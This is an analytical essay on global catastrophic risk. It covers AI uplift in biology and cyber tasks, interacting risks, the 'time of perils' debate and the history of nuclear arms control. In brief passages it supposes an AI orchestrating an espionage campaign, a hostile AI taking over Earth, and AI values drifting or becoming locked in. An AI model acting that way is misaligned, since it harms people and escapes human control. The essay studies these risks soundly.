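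AI helped beginners much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On four of the sets, scores were also available for experts who had used only the internet, and beginners with AI beat them on three. The AI models often did better alone than with a beginner, which suggests that the beginners weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

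The two results are compatible if AI provides knowledge more effectively than practical skill. Laboratory work would then still be a barrier for beginners but much less of one for trained biologists, and neither study measured how much AI helps trained biologists. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025. Newer models are much more capable, so its results are weak evidence of what a beginner could do with AI today.

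The danger depends on how many people try as well as how often they succeed, and AI may change both. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely and three times as many people tried, the expected number of successes would be 4.2 times as high. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if a hundred times as many people gain the ability to do something terrible, past restraint is very weak evidence of what will happen.

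The evidence on cyber attacks is less exact. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that sophisticated attacks now require less skill, because AI can help find software flaws, write programs that exploit them and tailor fraudulent messages to their targets. It cites a November 2025 account by the AI company Anthropic of what the company called the first reported AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. The case shows that AI can do much of the work in an attack, but there is no comparison group to show how the attackers would have managed without it. There is still reason to expect AI to help more with cyber attacks than with biological ones, because attacking software is mostly computer work, which is where AI helped the beginners in biology most.

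### When one technology weakens the safeguards of another

Even if nobody uses AI or cyber weapons to build a nuclear bomb, they could make the existing bombs more dangerous. Governments avoid nuclear war partly through warning systems, reliable communications and time to check what is happening. The Federation of American Scientists describes several ways in which new technology could undermine these safeguards:

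- An attacker could corrupt the data that a warning or intelligence system relies on. Even a false suspicion of tampering could make leaders distrust accurate information.
- Some command centres and sensors serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A government might take an attack on one of them as an attempt to disable its nuclear weapons.
- AI can speed up analysis so much that leaders feel they must respond before anyone has checked the results.

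Cyber attacks are especially dangerous to safeguards that rely on backups. Suppose two warning systems each have a 1% chance of a false alarm during a crisis. If they fail independently, the chance that both give a false alarm is 0.01%. If an intruder also has a 0.5% chance of fooling both at once, that chance rises to about 0.51%, which is 51 times as high. An engineer who tested each system separately would see its failure rate rise only from 1% to about 1.5%.

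These numbers are invented. Real ones would be hard to get because, according to the report, there are few, if any, cases of AI-supported decisions in nuclear or near-nuclear crises from which to learn how such systems perform.

### When one disaster makes the next one worse

A disaster can also use up the resources people would need to deal with another. Arnscheidt and colleagues call a danger "latent" if it becomes active only under certain conditions. One example is the danger created by a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, the planet would warm very quickly while people were already struggling with the war or pandemic.

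If industrial society collapsed, survivors could salvage metal from ruined cities, but they might be unable to industrialize again because earlier generations had already burned the most accessible coal and oil. Isolated populations might become too small to cooperate effectively and then die out. A catastrophe could therefore lead to extinction even if it left the Earth habitable.

Ord is sceptical that "double catastrophes" add much to the total risk. If two independent disasters each have a one in 100 chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000. The combination matters only if the first disaster is fairly likely and makes the second much more likely. Ord told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to find plausible numbers that gave a large effect.

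A moderate increase in a large risk can matter far more than a dramatic increase in a small one. Ord estimates the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at about one in 10,000 per century. If there were a one in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would make such an extinction ten times as likely, the overall risk would rise to 1.45 in 10,000, an increase of less than 0.005 percentage points. But if the ordinary strain of climate change raised the risk posed by some other technology from 10% to 11%, the increase would be more than 200 times as large.

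Ord's argument is weaker when the disasters have a common cause. In the earlier example, the possibility of war raised the chance of two or more catastrophes from 2.8% to 4.9%, although the chance of each one stayed at 10%. Ord also said that few people had tried to construct strong cases and that he was open to seeing them.

### When one technology reduces the danger of another

Ord calls the opposite of a risk factor a "security factor". Some security factors come from responses to earlier disasters. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) says that COVID-19 exposed weaknesses in global institutions but also spurred innovation in vaccines, which could help against an engineered pandemic. One weapon can even reduce the danger from another, as when nuclear deterrence made it easier for the United States to give up biological weapons.

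Research on one subject can also reveal a danger in another. Scientists didn't work out the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet, until the early 1980s, almost forty years after the first nuclear weapons were built. Ord told 80,000 Hours that planetary exploration helped because it made scientists think about very different atmospheres, such as that of Mars, which has planet-wide dust storms. The danger remained after the discovery, but governments could now take it into account.

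The same technology can strengthen both attack and defence. In the earlier software example, an average of one serious flaw was open at any time. If AI helps attackers find twice as many flaws but lets defenders fix each in half the time, the average is still one. If defenders cut the repair time by less than half, the danger grows. Organizations that install updates slowly could be worse off even if the best-defended ones are safer.

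### Risk as a property of the whole system

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that humanity faces global catastrophic "risk – not risks", where a catastrophe means roughly the death of at least 10% of humanity. In their view, lists of separate threats leave out much of the danger, because the harm from a war or pathogen also depends on how vulnerable the world is and how the damage spreads. The same weakness can make several threats worse. For example, the number of air passengers rose from two to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019, which would help a new disease spread whether it was natural or engineered.

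Closer connections between countries also have benefits, since a country with a poor harvest can import food. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare this to tying together 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Each is then less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Suppose each separate ladder has a 1% chance of falling, and tying them together cuts this to 0.1%. The expected number of falls drops from 1 to 0.1, but the chance of losing every ladder rises from practically zero to 0.1%. A long run of small successes could therefore hide a growing danger of total failure.

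It is less clear that the world as a whole has become more vulnerable. Ord thinks people are probably safer from natural hazards than their ancestors were, partly because they live on more continents and grow more kinds of crops. But Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that food production increasingly depends on a few staple grains, companies and countries. People could be both safer from regional disasters and more exposed to global ones.

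Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that talking about a "global system" can hide who is responsible. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead advanced AI development. If most of the danger comes from a few such actors, restraining them may be more practical than making the whole world more resilient.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The paper distinguishes the "decisive" hypothesis, in which an AI catastrophe happens suddenly, from the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which disruptions build up gradually. These disruptions include harms that people usually regard as social problems, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and job losses. Once they have weakened society enough, a fairly minor event could trigger collapse.

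Under the accumulative hypothesis, damage builds up. Suppose society suffers one serious shock a decade, and the first has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse. If society recovers fully each time, the chance of collapse after five shocks is 4.9%. If each shock weakens society so much that the next is twice as likely to cause collapse, the chance is 28%. The hypothesis therefore depends heavily on how well societies recover between shocks. Rules that covered only the most powerful AI models might prevent a takeover but leave this danger in place, because weaker systems could cause many of the disruptions.

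### How to test these accounts

Accounts of interacting dangers are hard to disprove. Arnscheidt and colleagues concede that people can't know the full state of the global system, or agree on all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* doesn't specify where the critical thresholds lie. Without a specified threshold, decades of disruption with no collapse don't count against the accumulative hypothesis, because its supporters can say society hasn't reached the threshold yet.

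Stories about several disasters may also be more convincing than they should be. 80,000 Hours host Robert Wiblin suggested that people find a story more likely when extra details make it more vivid, even though each added event makes the whole sequence less likely.

Researchers could use smaller events to test whether disasters amplify one another, by comparing regions that suffered two kinds of shock with similar regions that suffered only one or neither. If a drought alone cuts incomes by 2% and a trade ban alone cuts them by 1%, the two together should cut incomes by about 3% if neither amplifies the other, so a loss well above 3% would be evidence of amplification. The researchers would have to choose the shocks in advance, because it is easy to find an interaction after a disaster has spread. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that warning signs of sudden collapse in complex systems have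 often been more useful for explaining past events than for predicting new ones.

Researchers could test the accumulative hypothesis by measuring how long banks, hospitals and power networks take to recover from failures of similar size. Its supporters would first have to specify how much recovery must slow to show a dangerous loss of resilience. If AI-related disruptions became more common over a decade but recovery times stayed the same or fell, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

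Claims about particular pairs of technologies are easier to test. Researchers could repeat the biology trial with each new generation of AI models, but they would need more people than Hong and colleagues, who had fewer than 80 in each group. If 6% of beginners succeed without AI, a trial needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%.

Researchers could simulate nuclear crises in which randomly chosen officers receive corrupted data from warning systems and the rest receive accurate data. They could then compare how often each group recommends escalation and test whether a slower decision process reduces the difference. The officers would know that the missiles weren't real, so they might choose differently in a real crisis, but researchers could still learn which errors officers fail to notice.

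## Whether a period of high risk will end

The total risk may be high today without staying high. On the EA Forum, the "time of perils hypothesis" is the view that humanity is living through a period of unusually high existential risk. This could be true even if the danger never passed. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, states a stronger version in *High risk, low reward*, in which the danger lasts for a few hundred years and a civilization that survives it faces little risk afterwards.

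The stronger form matters because a high risk that never ends makes a long future very unlikely. At a constant 20% risk per century, the chance of surviving 50 centuries is about one in 70,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that anyone who thinks the hazard rate is high now can hope for a long future only if the high rate is temporary. The rate would have to fall far and soon, then stay low.

People who think existential risk is high mostly blame new technologies with unprecedented power to destroy. Thorstad points out that by the same reasoning, the risk should rise, since future technologies will probably be even more powerful. Anyone who expects the risk to fall needs a reason to think that our ability to protect ourselves will overtake our power to destroy.

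### How far and how soon

Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, every century carries the same existential risk r, and nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The expected number of centuries is then

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

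Suppose that people cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and leave the risk in each later century at r. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth 1/r centuries, counting this one and those expected to follow. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of f centuries, whatever the level of risk. For example, halving the risk from 20% to 10% adds ten percentage points to the chance of gaining five centuries, and halving it from 2% to 1% adds one percentage point to the chance of gaining fifty, so the expected gain is half a century in both cases.

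This is awkward for people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty. In this model, high risk means that people saved from one catastrophe soon face another. Even under more generous assumptions, the value of reducing a high risk remains modest. If each century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 times that value. Even if people could cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century, the gain would be only five ninths of a century's value.

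A time of perils changes the result. Let the risk be r for N centuries and a much lower r₁ in every century after that. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

f × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × (1 − r₁)/r₁

centuries. The first part is the gain during the perilous period, which is always less than f. The second is the better chance of reaching the safe period. Thorstad works out the total for a 10% cut when the perilous risk is 20% per century.

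| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Suppose there are two perilous centuries, followed by a risk of 0.1%. The cut lowers this century's risk from 20% to 18%, which raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. The chance of surviving the second century is 80%, and the safe period is worth 999 centuries, so the gain is about 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or 16 centuries. With ten perilous centuries, the chance of surviving the other nine is only 13%, and the gain falls to 2.8 centuries.

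Thorstad compares humanity in a period of high risk to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to put great effort into staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

The table also shows how far the risk has to fall. A risk of 0.1% per century is one in 100,000 a year, slightly below the one in 87,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave as a probable upper limit for natural extinction. A risk of 0.01% per century equals Ord's estimate for all natural causes. To reach the bottom row, a civilization with technology far beyond today's would therefore have to be no more likely to destroy itself than natural causes are to destroy ours now.

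### Growing wiser

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because it had "become powerful without becoming commensurately wise", and hoped its wisdom could catch up. Ord compares humanity to a child that has yet to acquire patience, prudence, unity and other "civilizational virtues". Thorstad replies that neither explains why these virtues should grow quickly, or how they would make existential risk hundreds of times lower.

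He tries to estimate what unity could achieve. If a country has 5% of the world's population, a government that cares only about its own people already counts a twentieth of the benefit of preventing extinction. If it came to care about everyone, it would count at most 20 times as much. For India or China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

This estimate covers only the incentive to reduce danger. Unity would also remove some reasons for creating danger, since a world with one government wouldn't need nuclear weapons to deter a rival. The effect on risk could therefore be greater than Thorstad allows. But unity on that scale would require the most heavily armed states to give up their independence on security, and neither Ord nor Sagan describes how that would happen.

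Governments might become more patient if someone represented future generations, and some countries have created citizens' assemblies or commissioners to do so. Thorstad accepts that such bodies have led governments to take climate change more seriously, but he doubts that they could get today's voters to make great sacrifices for people in the far future, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. The record of nuclear, biological and cyber governance can help to show whether governments have in fact become wiser about dangerous technology.

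### Growing richer

Economists have proposed that pollution first rises and then falls as a country develops, a pattern called an environmental Kuznets curve. Poor countries accept dirty air in return for growth, while rich ones can afford to clean it up and care less about a little extra income. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that existential risk could follow a similar curve, and he and Trammell gave the argument a new model in their 2024 paper.

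In that model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the hazard rate as

c · A^α · x^β,

where A is the level of technology, which sets how much the world could consume, and x is the share of this that people do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for early detection of pandemics. Because α is positive, every advance in technology makes the world more dangerous unless people give up more. The model also assumes that β is greater than α. This means that people can always lower the hazard without becoming poorer, by devoting all the gains from new technology to safety.

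How much they choose to give up depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the paper's main example, γ is 1.5. If consumption is measured in multiples of the level at which life is just worth living, then going from 1 to 4 adds one unit of wellbeing, from 4 to 16 adds half a unit, and from 16 to 64 adds a quarter. Wellbeing never exceeds two units, however rich people become.

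An ideal government gives up consumption until the last bit it keeps is worth as much as the safety it could provide. At first people are poor and the hazard is low, so the government gives up nothing and the hazard rises with technology. Later, extra consumption is worth less and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future, so the government gives up a growing share. The outcome depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and humanity has a chance of surviving forever. If γ is 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. If γ is less than 1, the hazard settles at a constant level. In both of these last cases, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that support a γ above 1.

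In their simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, and the hazard is 0.1% in 2024 and starts to fall around 2050. The chance of surviving forever from 2024 is about 65%. They chose some inputs to match outside estimates and others to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast.

In the long run in this example, consumption grows by 0.8% a year and the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, so the hazard takes about 170 years to halve. At that pace, it would take over a thousand years to fall from its peak to 0.1% per century, the middle row of Thorstad's table. More than nine tenths of the cumulative hazard comes after the peak. Humanity still has a good chance of permanent survival because the hazard never stops falling. Wealth can therefore explain why the danger might end, but in this example the danger doesn't end within a few centuries.

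#### Objections to the curve

Thorstad calls the 2020 version one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but has several objections. In that version, risk rises with consumption, which fits climate change, but the people who estimate existential risk at 10% or 20% worry mainly about AI and engineered pathogens, where the danger comes from new technology. He also doubts that moving workers and researchers into safety always makes the world safer. Stopping a large asteroid, for example, would require learning to deflect it, and Ord thinks developing this ability now would be a mistake because someone might use it to steer an asteroid toward Earth.

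Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their newer model is robust to this criticism. It does address the point about consumption, because the hazard now depends directly on technology. But they handle the problem raised by the asteroid example only by assuming that β is greater than α. If technology adds to the danger faster than sacrifice can reduce it, catastrophe can be avoided only if consumption falls to zero.

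A more serious objection is that real governments don't behave like the ideal one. Safety from extinction is a global public good: every country benefits whoever pays, so each would prefer to leave the cost to others. A country with 5% of the world's population gets about 5% of the benefit. If every government counted only that share, then with the simulation's numbers they would start reducing the risk roughly a century too late, and humanity's chance of permanent survival would drop from 65% to a few percent at most. The hazard would still rise and then fall, but humanity would probably go extinct before the period of high risk ended.

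Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their results, and they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from ideal. They also point out that the share of resources going to safety has risen. Three hundred years ago, people hardly had the idea that humanity might destroy itself, so they spent nothing on preventing it. Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much higher, because Ord's estimate leaves out the income that societies forgo by regulating dangerous activities.

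High risk might itself discourage spending on safety. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the danger of extinction makes societies less patient, because investments in the future pay off only if people survive to benefit. If people discount future benefits by 2% a year, a benefit of $1 a year forever is worth $50 today. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year lowers this to about $48, and a risk of 3% a year lowers it to $20. The effect is weak at most of the risk levels that forecasters estimate, but it could be strong in an acute crisis, when safety would be most urgent.

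The curve also depends on the assumption that people remain in charge. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what happens if powerful AI systems acquire fixed values before anyone recognizes that rising consumption adds to existential risk. The systems might then underestimate the danger and never act to reduce it, however rich the world became.

#### What the curve implies for speed

Good policy would strengthen the case for faster progress, though the effect may be small. In the simulation, suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips a decade of exposure to risk.

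Policy matters more when the danger comes from developing technology. Without policy, faster progress lowers total risk only if the exponent ζ, which measures how strongly the hazard responds to speed, is below 1. Once an ideal government is giving up consumption for safety, the threshold for a brief acceleration rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and γ. The threshold rises because the government tightens its controls in response to a faster flow of dangerous experiments.

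Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect, because in it one safety measure covers any number of experiments at the same cost. That is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which works equally well however many laboratories are open, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy.

### Space and other lasting protections

Sagan also argued that every surviving civilization has to settle other worlds, because a single disaster can destroy everyone on one planet. This argument is strong when applied to natural disasters, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer asteroid strikes or giant eruptions in quick succession. But Ord estimates the risk from natural disasters at one in 10,000 this century and the total risk at one in six, so eliminating natural disasters would leave more than 99.9% of the risk.

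Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would help much with the other risks. A hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars too, and so could people who wanted to spread a pathogen. If the risk on Earth is 20% per century and three quarters of that would also reach Mars, even a perfectly self-sufficient colony can't bring the risk of extinction below 15% per century. Distance would offer better protection if people lived around many stars, because a threat might take years to travel between them. But settling other stars is thousands of years away, too late to make the perilous period short.

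Space is only one of the protections that led Shulman to expect existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries. The others include wealth and technology that protect people from natural disasters, cheap ways to detect and block pathogens, food supplies that could outlast a nuclear winter, and local production that could recover from the collapse of world trade. These would reduce people's exposure to hazards. For example, if every building could filter viruses out of its air, people would still know how to make a dangerous virus, but the virus would do much less harm.

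Other items depend on institutions. Shulman suggests that AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. In Bostrom's terms, this would stabilize the world without removing the vulnerability. Such a system could also keep a tyranny in power for that long.

### AI as the way out

Many people who expect a short time of perils rely on AI to end it. They hope that aligned AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals match human values, would protect humanity from all other dangers. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. So doubts about wisdom, wealth and space don't settle whether the danger will pass.

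In a report by David Bernard, the research organization Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that a strong version of the idea might need. The report doesn't assign probabilities to them, but as an illustration it calculates that if all 18 are necessary and independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.00038%. At 75% each, it is 0.56%.

Those figures are too low as estimates of whether the danger will pass. Bernard notes that the premises are correlated and that some may be unnecessary. They also come from an argument that reducing existential risk has overwhelming value, so several concern matters such as whether animals will have good lives or whether future people count as much as present ones. The fall in risk itself depends mainly on five:

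- Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
- It also removes the risk from any misaligned AI that someone builds later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Bad actors never gain control of an AI that simply does what its developers want.
- No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

If each of these has an independent 75% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 24%. At 50% each, it is 3%. Humanity also has to reach aligned AI without an earlier catastrophe. Another premise in the case for urgent action is that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI, but if aligned AI turned out to be easy to build, there would be less danger now and a better chance of lasting safety.

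Some of the five conditions are harder to meet than they look. Rethink Priorities considers a case where attackers with biological weapons have a lasting advantage over defenders. A capable AI might then have to stop people from using the weapons, which could require more surveillance than the public would accept. War between great powers might be even harder to prevent, particularly if AI speeds up arms races. Staying aligned indefinitely is also a much stronger condition than starting out aligned. If the chance of an AI's values drifting disastrously were 1% per century, later risk could never fall below the level in the top row of Thorstad's table.

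#### Many inventions at once

AI could also make the period more dangerous by bringing other inventions sooner. Rethink Priorities says that even aligned AI might raise existential risk by speeding up fields such as bioengineering. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction, and leave people little time to decide how to handle each development.

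Whether this raises the total risk depends on how fast protection can grow. Suppose ten dangerous inventions each add 0.2% a year to the hazard for five years, until people finish a defence against them. If one invention arrives every ten years, the cumulative hazard is 10 × 5 × 0.2%, or 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. Now suppose AI brings one invention a year.

- If AI also makes it ten times faster to build each defence, the chance falls to 1%.
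- If governments can work on only one defence at a time and still need five years for each, a queue builds up. The last defence is ready 41 years after the invention it guards against, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 37%.

AI seems more likely to speed up designing a vaccine than negotiating a treaty. Inventions that people can control only by agreement are therefore the most dangerous.

The critical period could be very short. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the takeoff to AI that outperforms top experts lasts 18 months. But a shorter period does little by itself to raise the value of reducing risk. In Thorstad's model, with a later risk of 0.1%, shortening the dangerous period from two centuries to one raises the value of a 10% cut in risk from 16 centuries to only 20. Making the later risk ten times lower instead raises that value to 160 centuries. The hypothesis therefore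 depends much less on how quickly AI arrives than on whether AI would keep the risk low afterwards.

### How much confidence is enough

None of these arguments shows that the danger will pass, but some philosophers think they don't have to. Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1% chance of an extremely valuable future is enough to make the expected stakes high. So calling the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", as Thorstad does, doesn't show that the stakes are low. Critics would have to show that a safe future is vanishingly unlikely. Shulman, quoted by Rethink Priorities, thinks a safe future is more than 50% likely.

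In Thorstad's table, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries if the risk stays at 20% per century forever. Adding a 1% chance of the table's best case, in which the same cut is worth 160 centuries, raises the expected value to 1.7 centuries. A 1% chance of the case in which the cut is worth 16 centuries raises it only to 0.26. Chappell's argument is therefore strongest for futures with extremely low risk, which are also the least plausible.

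In reply, Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to assigning a probability like 1% without new evidence. The versions of the hypothesis behind the largest estimates combine four claims: existential risk is now 10% or 20% per century, it will fall dramatically within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and it will then stay low without exception for a million or even a billion years. He finds it far from obvious that the combination has a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. He argues that most detailed stories about the far future must have tiny probabilities, since they can't all be true, and gives the example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever.

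Chappell replied in the comments that the carol story is not remotely as credible as the time of perils, and that his post used 1% to illustrate a point about how expected value works. He seems right about the logic, because a case can be inconclusive and still deserve a probability of 1%, 10% or more. Thorstad has explained that he writes "inconclusive" to let readers judge for themselves, since referees would object to a personal probability that his arguments didn't support. The probability itself remains in dispute. At one in 100,000, even the case worth 160 centuries adds less than 0.002 centuries to the expected value.

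The most demanding of the four claims is that risk stays extremely low for a million years, but a long future doesn't require a sudden drop. A commenter on Chappell's post objected that it would require implausibly tiny risks in every distant century, but withdrew the objection after working out that the risk only has to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. If the risk is 1/5 in this century, 1/6 in the next, 1/7 in the third, and so on, the chance of surviving N centuries is 4/(N + 4). Catastrophe is then eventually certain, but the expected length of the future is infinite.

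This pattern doesn't require the world to become safer. Someone who thinks the risk is constant but doesn't know its level, and whose average guess is 20%, could make exactly these forecasts, for the same reason that Laplace's estimate falls with each safe year. But the infinite total builds up very slowly. Humanity's expected survival over the first million centuries is only 49 centuries, and a 10% cut in this century's risk adds 1.2 centuries. That is about twelve times what the cut would add under a known, constant risk of 20%, but less than a tenth of what it would add if the risk dropped to 0.1% after two centuries.

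## The nuclear record

Governments have spent longer trying to control nuclear weapons than any other technology that could cause a global catastrophe. If institutions make such technologies safer, the danger from nuclear weapons should have fallen as those institutions grew, and the gains should have lasted.

### From a world authority to arms limits

The earliest and boldest plan came in March 1946, when a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a world authority that would own all uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. The committee didn't trust inspection alone, because inspectors would have to guess whether a country wanted its reactor for electricity or for bombs. If no country could lawfully run such a plant, finding a country running one would be enough to prove a violation.

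The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. His version added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and was already working on a bomb of its own. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

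Later agreements required much less. In 1957, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons, but doesn't own the mines or run the plants.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to two agreements within a year. The US government had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, so the two governments set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline". They also agreed with Britain to a partial test ban, which forbids nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. The ban left out underground tests because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. About three quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place underground.

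The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970 and now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

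In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers and missile defences. They didn't limit warheads, so both put several on each missile. Real cuts began in 1987, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors watch. In 1991, the two countries signed a treaty cutting long-range weapons and separately promised to withdraw thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or any inspection.

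### How inspectors count bomb material

NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA "safeguards" on all their nuclear material. The system is a kind of audit:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant that handles it.
2. Each plant records what it holds, receives and ships, and the country reports the totals.
3. Inspectors compare the records with the material. They count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras show whether anyone moved material between visits.
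4. Inspectors calculate how much material should be there and compare this with what they found.
5. If the country can't explain a gap, the IAEA's board can find it in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council.

The calculation in the fourth step is

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should hold 110. If inspectors find only 98, 12 kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so this gap would be serious. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

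Bomb material cannot multiply and is hard to produce. Making it takes either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a reprocessing plant. There are few such plants, so a small inspectorate can watch them. But if a large plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kilograms could disappear within the margin of error, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore have to rely heavily on cameras and continuous monitoring.

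A bigger weakness is that an audit covers only what a country declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them swab surfaces for traces of undeclared material. Countries can refuse to sign it, but the IAEA clearly learned from its failure in Iraq and changed its method within six years.

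Detecting a violation doesn't stop it. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted, and 14 years later it tested a bomb. More recently, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The United States and Israel then attacked Iranian facilities that were under safeguards. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that these attacks were a major grievance at this year's treaty conference. Safeguards also don't cover the nuclear powers' warheads, which are the main source of the danger.

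### Near misses and what changed after them

On 27 October 1962, American ships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer on board later said that the exhausted captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and that another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Other veterans' accounts cast doubt on whether the captain gave that order. *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Savranskaya, 2005) examines the evidence. The hotline would not have helped, because the submarine was out of contact with Moscow. The story became widely known only about 40 years later, too late for American officials to learn from it during the Cold War.

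In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged this a false alarm, partly because ground radar had detected nothing and he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. The Soviet Union later added a cross-check with a satellite in a different orbit, but kept the incident secret.

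Weeks later, a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its own forces on alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 described the danger as serious, though some historians doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks, and in 1988 they agreed to notify each other of long-range missile tests.

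In January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. Some specialists think Russia was nowhere near launching its weapons. Norway had informed Russia in advance, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews. The countries improved their notification procedures afterwards. In 2000, Russia and the United States also agreed to build a centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but they never opened it.

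#### Whether military organizations learn

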